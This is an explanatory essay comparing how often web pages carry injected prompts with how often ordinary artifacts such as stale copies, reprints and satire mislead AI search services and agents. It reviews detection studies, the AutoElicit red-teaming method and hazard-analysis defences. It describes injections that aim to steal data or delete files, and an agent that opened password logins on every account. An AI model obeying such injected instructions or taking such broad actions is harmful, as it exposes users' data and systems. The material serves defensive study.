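Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases made by varying the wording of known attacks. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as injected instructions. These were on 9,676 of the 1.2 billion pages, or about 8 per million. Only 285 websites hosted them, since one owner can put the same instruction on thousands of pages.

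The injections found in the wild were mostly crude. Across the crawl and the team's two additional sources, more than half were meant to disrupt AI systems, usually by making them produce nonsense, and only 13 of 15,387 were meant to extract secret data. About 45% of the injections in the crawl were in HTTP headers, so they would never reach a model through software that passes it only the page's text.

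The team also tested whether models followed injected instructions. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, the highest rate was 8%, for smaller models that received a page as plain text. The rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the format preserved the page's structure. Converting pages to plain text can therefore make a model more likely to follow an injection, and can also hide that a name belongs to a byline. Preserving more structure might help with both problems.

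Google ran its own scan and found that most of the text matching its search patterns was harmless, such as research papers, educational blog posts and security articles about prompt injection. It therefore used Gemini to classify each suspicious passage as either part of the page's overall narrative or out of place, and then had people check the results.

Google found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, instructions meant to keep AI systems away, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. It regards an instruction that asks an AI summary to add useful context as benign, even though the author wanted to steer an AI system. Google didn't publish a page count for its scan, so we can't calculate a rate to compare with the 8 per million. It reported a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026.

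### How the rates compare

Some features that can mislead AI systems are thousands of times more common than injected instructions:

| Feature | Rate per million | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | 8 | Web pages, October 2025 |
| Near-duplicate of another document | 30,400 | Documents in C4 |
| News article with a near-copy at another outlet | 189,000 | English-language articles, 2017–2019 |
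| JSON-LD block, which three AI search services failed to read | About 400,000 | Popular homepages |

C4 is the closest comparison because it also draws on Common Crawl. For injections to be as common as near-duplicates were in C4, the keyword search would have to have found only about one in 3,800 of them. It must have missed some, since an attacker can avoid familiar phrases, and Google points out that the archive leaves out most social media. Even so, errors of that size seem unlikely.

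The comparison is a much weaker guide to how many errors each feature causes, because most reprints are accurate and models don't act on most injections. For most benign artifacts, nobody has measured both how often a model encounters one and how often it then makes an error.

The samples also come from an archive rather than from the pages that AI systems read. An attacker can choose a page that a particular agent is likely to visit, so the risk to that agent may be far above 8 in a million. Nobody places old news and cookie banners to reach a particular agent, but they are common on the sites that agents visit.

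### Why security checks let innocent text through

A detector for prompt injection looks for signs that somebody wanted to influence a model. Khodayari and colleagues prioritised concealed text, such as text in a tiny font or nearly the same colour as its background, and phrases like "if you are an LLM". If Harwick library's website still lists last year's opening hours, Google's filter would rightly let them through, because none of its stages tests whether the text is true. This becomes a problem if a developer assumes that any page that passes the filter is reliable.

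The filter can also cause errors. In the crawl, 10,674 of the pages that matched a phrase contained no confirmed injection. A service that dropped every matching page would lose almost none of the web but many of the best pages about prompt injection. This would create a small data void, and someone who asked how to defend against prompt injection might get an answer based on the pages that remained.

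The usual measure in security tests, attack success rate, has a similar gap. It measures how often a system does what the attacker wanted, so it can't be applied when there is no attacker. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) uses a measure that could be. Its "drift rate" is the share of an agent's verdicts that are wrong, excluding questions on which the agent declined to give a verdict. If an agent receives 100 questions, declines 20 and gets 20 of the other 80 wrong, its drift rate is 25%.

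The researchers planted false text in one, three or five of every ten passages that the agent retrieved. They wrote some of it in the neutral tone of a news agency, so it read like a wire story with an honest mistake. The same test could therefore measure how real newspaper errors affect the agent. A tester would still need to subtract the agent's error rate with clean passages.

### Treating every page as untrusted

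Security engineers can reasonably reply that a system that trusts nothing from the web doesn't need to know whether a page is malicious or merely wrong. According to The Decoder, *AI Agent Traps* calls for developers to treat the whole information environment as a potential threat. OWASP's project leaders advise developers to assume that the model will be fooled and to build the rest of the system so that "nothing important breaks".

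Restricting an agent's permissions works well for preventing unwanted actions. In an article by the security company ReversingLabs, Dave Hayes of the software firm FusionAuth argues that developers should limit which records an agent can reach and how long its access lasts. An agent that can't spend money won't buy a subscription, whether an advert or a criminal prompted it to.

When an AI system answers questions from web pages, "untrusted" has to apply separately to a page's instructions and its factual claims. A model can decline to follow the instructions and still accept the claims as true. An AI search service has to accept some claims from the web, or it would have nothing to report. Perfectly separating instructions from data would therefore stop prompt injection, but it wouldn't prevent a model from repeating the false claim about Cwmbran's roundabout record.

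In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) extends distrust to retrieved facts, arguing that agents should check them against other evidence and judge how trustworthy each source is, using methods from automated fact-checking. He presents these checks as a defence against attackers, but they could also catch an honest error, unless the only other evidence is reprints of the same claim.

### Rare attacks and common accidents

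Another reply is that frequency is the wrong measure. An attacker looks for the worst thing a system can be made to do and repeats it, while any harm from an outdated page is accidental. Attackers also adapt, so a low rate this year is weak evidence of a low rate next year. Google expects injected instructions to become more common and more sophisticated, partly because AI agents make attacks cheaper to run.

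As a rough calculation, suppose a model reads random pages from the crawl and follows 8% of the injections, the highest rate in the trials. It would follow about 0.65 injections per million pages. If ordinary features of pages also misled it on one page in 10,000, an invented figure, they would cause 100 errors per million pages. The average followed injection would then need to do about 155 times as much harm as the average error from ordinary features for the total harm from each to be equal.

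An injection that empties a bank account does far more harm than a wrong opening time, but most of the injections found so far are harmless requests for things like random numbers or a story about a tiger. The potential harm is a good reason to spend heavily on preventing attacks before they become common, but not a good reason to leave accidents out. Honest errors aren't always mild either, and Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert because of one.

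Severe harm can also occur without an attacker. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, published in February 2026, describes a case in which a user asked an agent to set up an account with limited access to a computer. The agent misread the task and allowed password logins for every account, which made the whole machine easier to break into.

The researchers searched for such cases with a system called AutoElicit. A language model takes an ordinary computer task, proposes a plausible harm, and slightly rewords the request to make that harm more likely. The agent attempts the task, and the system repeatedly revises the wording based on the result, while checking that the request stays realistic and harmless. Starting from 361 reworded requests, the researchers elicited harmful behaviour from Claude 4.5 Haiku in up to 72.5% of cases involving the operating system and 60.8% of cases involving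 several applications.

These rates measure how well AutoElicit finds failures, not how often users encounter them. They also come from changes to the user's request, not to web pages. AutoElicit's definition of harmful behaviour excludes general mistakes, such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save" when the agent knew that the user wanted to keep the file. An agent that pays the wrong amount because a page lists last year's fee has also understood what its user wants, so its error would probably count as a general mistake, even in a study about harm without attackers.

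### Accuracy as a separate discipline

Security teams could also reply that wrong answers are someone else's responsibility. Researchers in search and language technology, not security, made many of the measurements of benign artifacts. A security team that investigated every wrong opening time would also have less time for attackers. Respan points out that OWASP itself publishes a separate AI Testing Guide, which covers reliability and fairness as well as resistance to attack.

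Dividing the work this way makes sense if the people responsible for accuracy test for these problems. Many agent benchmarks leave such pages out or don't record when they contribute to a failure, so the security team and the accuracy team can both miss an accident, the first because it found no attack and the second because its tests didn't include the page.

Some of the repairs are also in software that matters to both teams. Suppose an attacker breaks into a clinic's website and changes its emergency number, and the clinic restores the page an hour later. An AI search service that stored the altered page could keep giving out the attacker's number for a day or more. A better policy for stored copies would protect patients from both the attack and an honest typing error.

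### Seven artifacts and four defences

The table compares the artifacts with four common defences. Nobody seems to have tested all of these combinations, so most of the entries are inferences from how each defence works and from the experiments on each artifact.

| Artifact | Filter for injected instructions | Limited permissions | Source labels | Asking the user first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old stored copy | No help | Limits actions, not false answers | Helps if the label gives the copy's age | Little help, since the user may not know the current fact |
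| Outdated page or snippet | No help | Limits actions, not false answers | Some help, but many dates are missing or misleading | Little help |
| Reprinted news | No help | Limits actions, not false answers | Could help, but may make a model reject true reports | Little help, since several links look convincing |
| Keyword stuffing | No help, though a spam filter may | Limits actions, not false answers | Little help | Some help if the user can check the claim |
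| Satire, bylines, shared names | No help | Limits actions, not false answers | Helps with satire and bylines, less with shared names | Helps if the user knows the person or the joke |
| Boilerplate and template text | No help, though an extractor may | Limits actions, not false answers | Some help in separating the article from the rest | Little help |
| Pop-ups, adverts, chat messages | May catch messages that read like commands | Prevents purchases and other serious actions | Some help if the agent sees the word "Advertisement" | Helps with purchases, but becomes tiresome for every cookie banner |

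The filter helps least because its makers designed it to find something else. Limited permissions are the most dependable defence for web agents, but they do almost nothing for AI search services. Google's system needed no special permissions to harm MacIsaac, because the harm came from people acting on a summary it wrote.

Source labels have worked less well in experiments than they appear to in the table. A note about a shared source made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject true claims, and fetch dates misled weaker models. A label is safer when the service shows it to a person, but then it helps only the people who read it.

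User confirmation is an imperfect last resort because people miss many of the same things, such as extras that a shop has selected in advance. The Decoder's summary of *AI Agent Traps* also lists approval fatigue, in which people who receive too many requests begin to approve them without looking. An attacker can cause this deliberately, but a long series of ordinary cookie banners might also cause it.

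### Hazard analysis without an adversary

Safety engineers have long worked on harm that nobody intended. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, deals with harm from a system working as designed. If low sun dazzles a car's camera, the car may fail to detect a pedestrian even though no part has broken and nobody has interfered with it. The standard calls a circumstance like the low sun a triggering condition. Engineers are supposed to look for such conditions, estimate the risk, improve the design or restrict its use, and test for conditions they haven't thought of. A benign web artifact is much like a triggering condition for an AI system.

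STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), developed by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT, is a more detailed procedure. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, then draws the system as a set of controllers, the actions they take and the feedback they receive. The analyst then looks for ways each action could be unsafe, and finally asks what could cause those unsafe actions.

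The clinic that corrects its emergency number at noon makes a convenient example. The loss is that a patient doesn't reach urgent care in time. The hazard is that an AI search service presents a number as current after the clinic has replaced it. The service controls two relevant actions, which are fetching the page and answering from a stored copy. STPA asks about four ways in which such actions can go wrong:

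| Way of going wrong | What it means for the clinic's number |
|---|---|
| A necessary action doesn't happen | The service answers at 12:20 without checking whether the page has changed |
| An action happens when it is unsafe | The service gives the number as current, although its copy dates from 11:55 |
| An action happens at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The service downloads the corrected page after the model has read the old copy |
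| An action stops too soon or goes on too long | The service reuses the old copy beyond the time limit set by the clinic |

In their tests, Chen and colleagues found behaviour that fits the first, second and fourth rows. The third row matches their tentative explanation for why OpenAI's service often fetched a new page but answered from the old one.

Most of the causes are gaps in feedback. The service misses the correction because it answers from a stored copy without checking the page. This leaves no entry in the clinic's server log, so the clinic doesn't find out about the wrong answer. The patient sees a confidently worded answer with no sign of its age. All of this can happen when everyone behaves reasonably and no component fails.

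The analysis then leads to requirements, such as having the service check the live page before it gives emergency contact details. If the check fails, the service could show the copy's age and tell the patient to confirm the number. The vendor could also give publishers a way to delete a stored copy after an urgent correction. A tester can check these requirements by changing a number on a test page and counting how many later answers still contain the old one. The requirements do not assume an attacker, but they would also limit the damage if an attacker altered a page and the clinic then repaired it.

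In the ReversingLabs article, Larry Maccherone of Lumenize reaches a similar view from the security side. He expects security teams to respond to OWASP's advice by adding more approval steps, and argues that agents need better feedback instead, so that people can detect a failure quickly, find its cause and prevent it from recurring. This approach would suit benign artifacts, because the cause is often a particular page that somebody could save and test again. It is less useful for irreversible actions such as payments, because finding the cause doesn't recover the money.

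Hazard analysis lists ways a system can fail but doesn't estimate their probabilities, so it can't replace the missing measurements of how often AI systems encounter these pages. It also covers only what the analysts think of. They might list "a joke without a label" as a triggering condition, but they couldn't list every joke, and the web adds new pages faster than anyone could review them. A carmaker can restrict a driving feature to certain roads or weather, but an AI search service that accepts any question has no comparable boundary unless its vendor creates one, for example by withholding automatic summaries about whether a named person has committed a crime.
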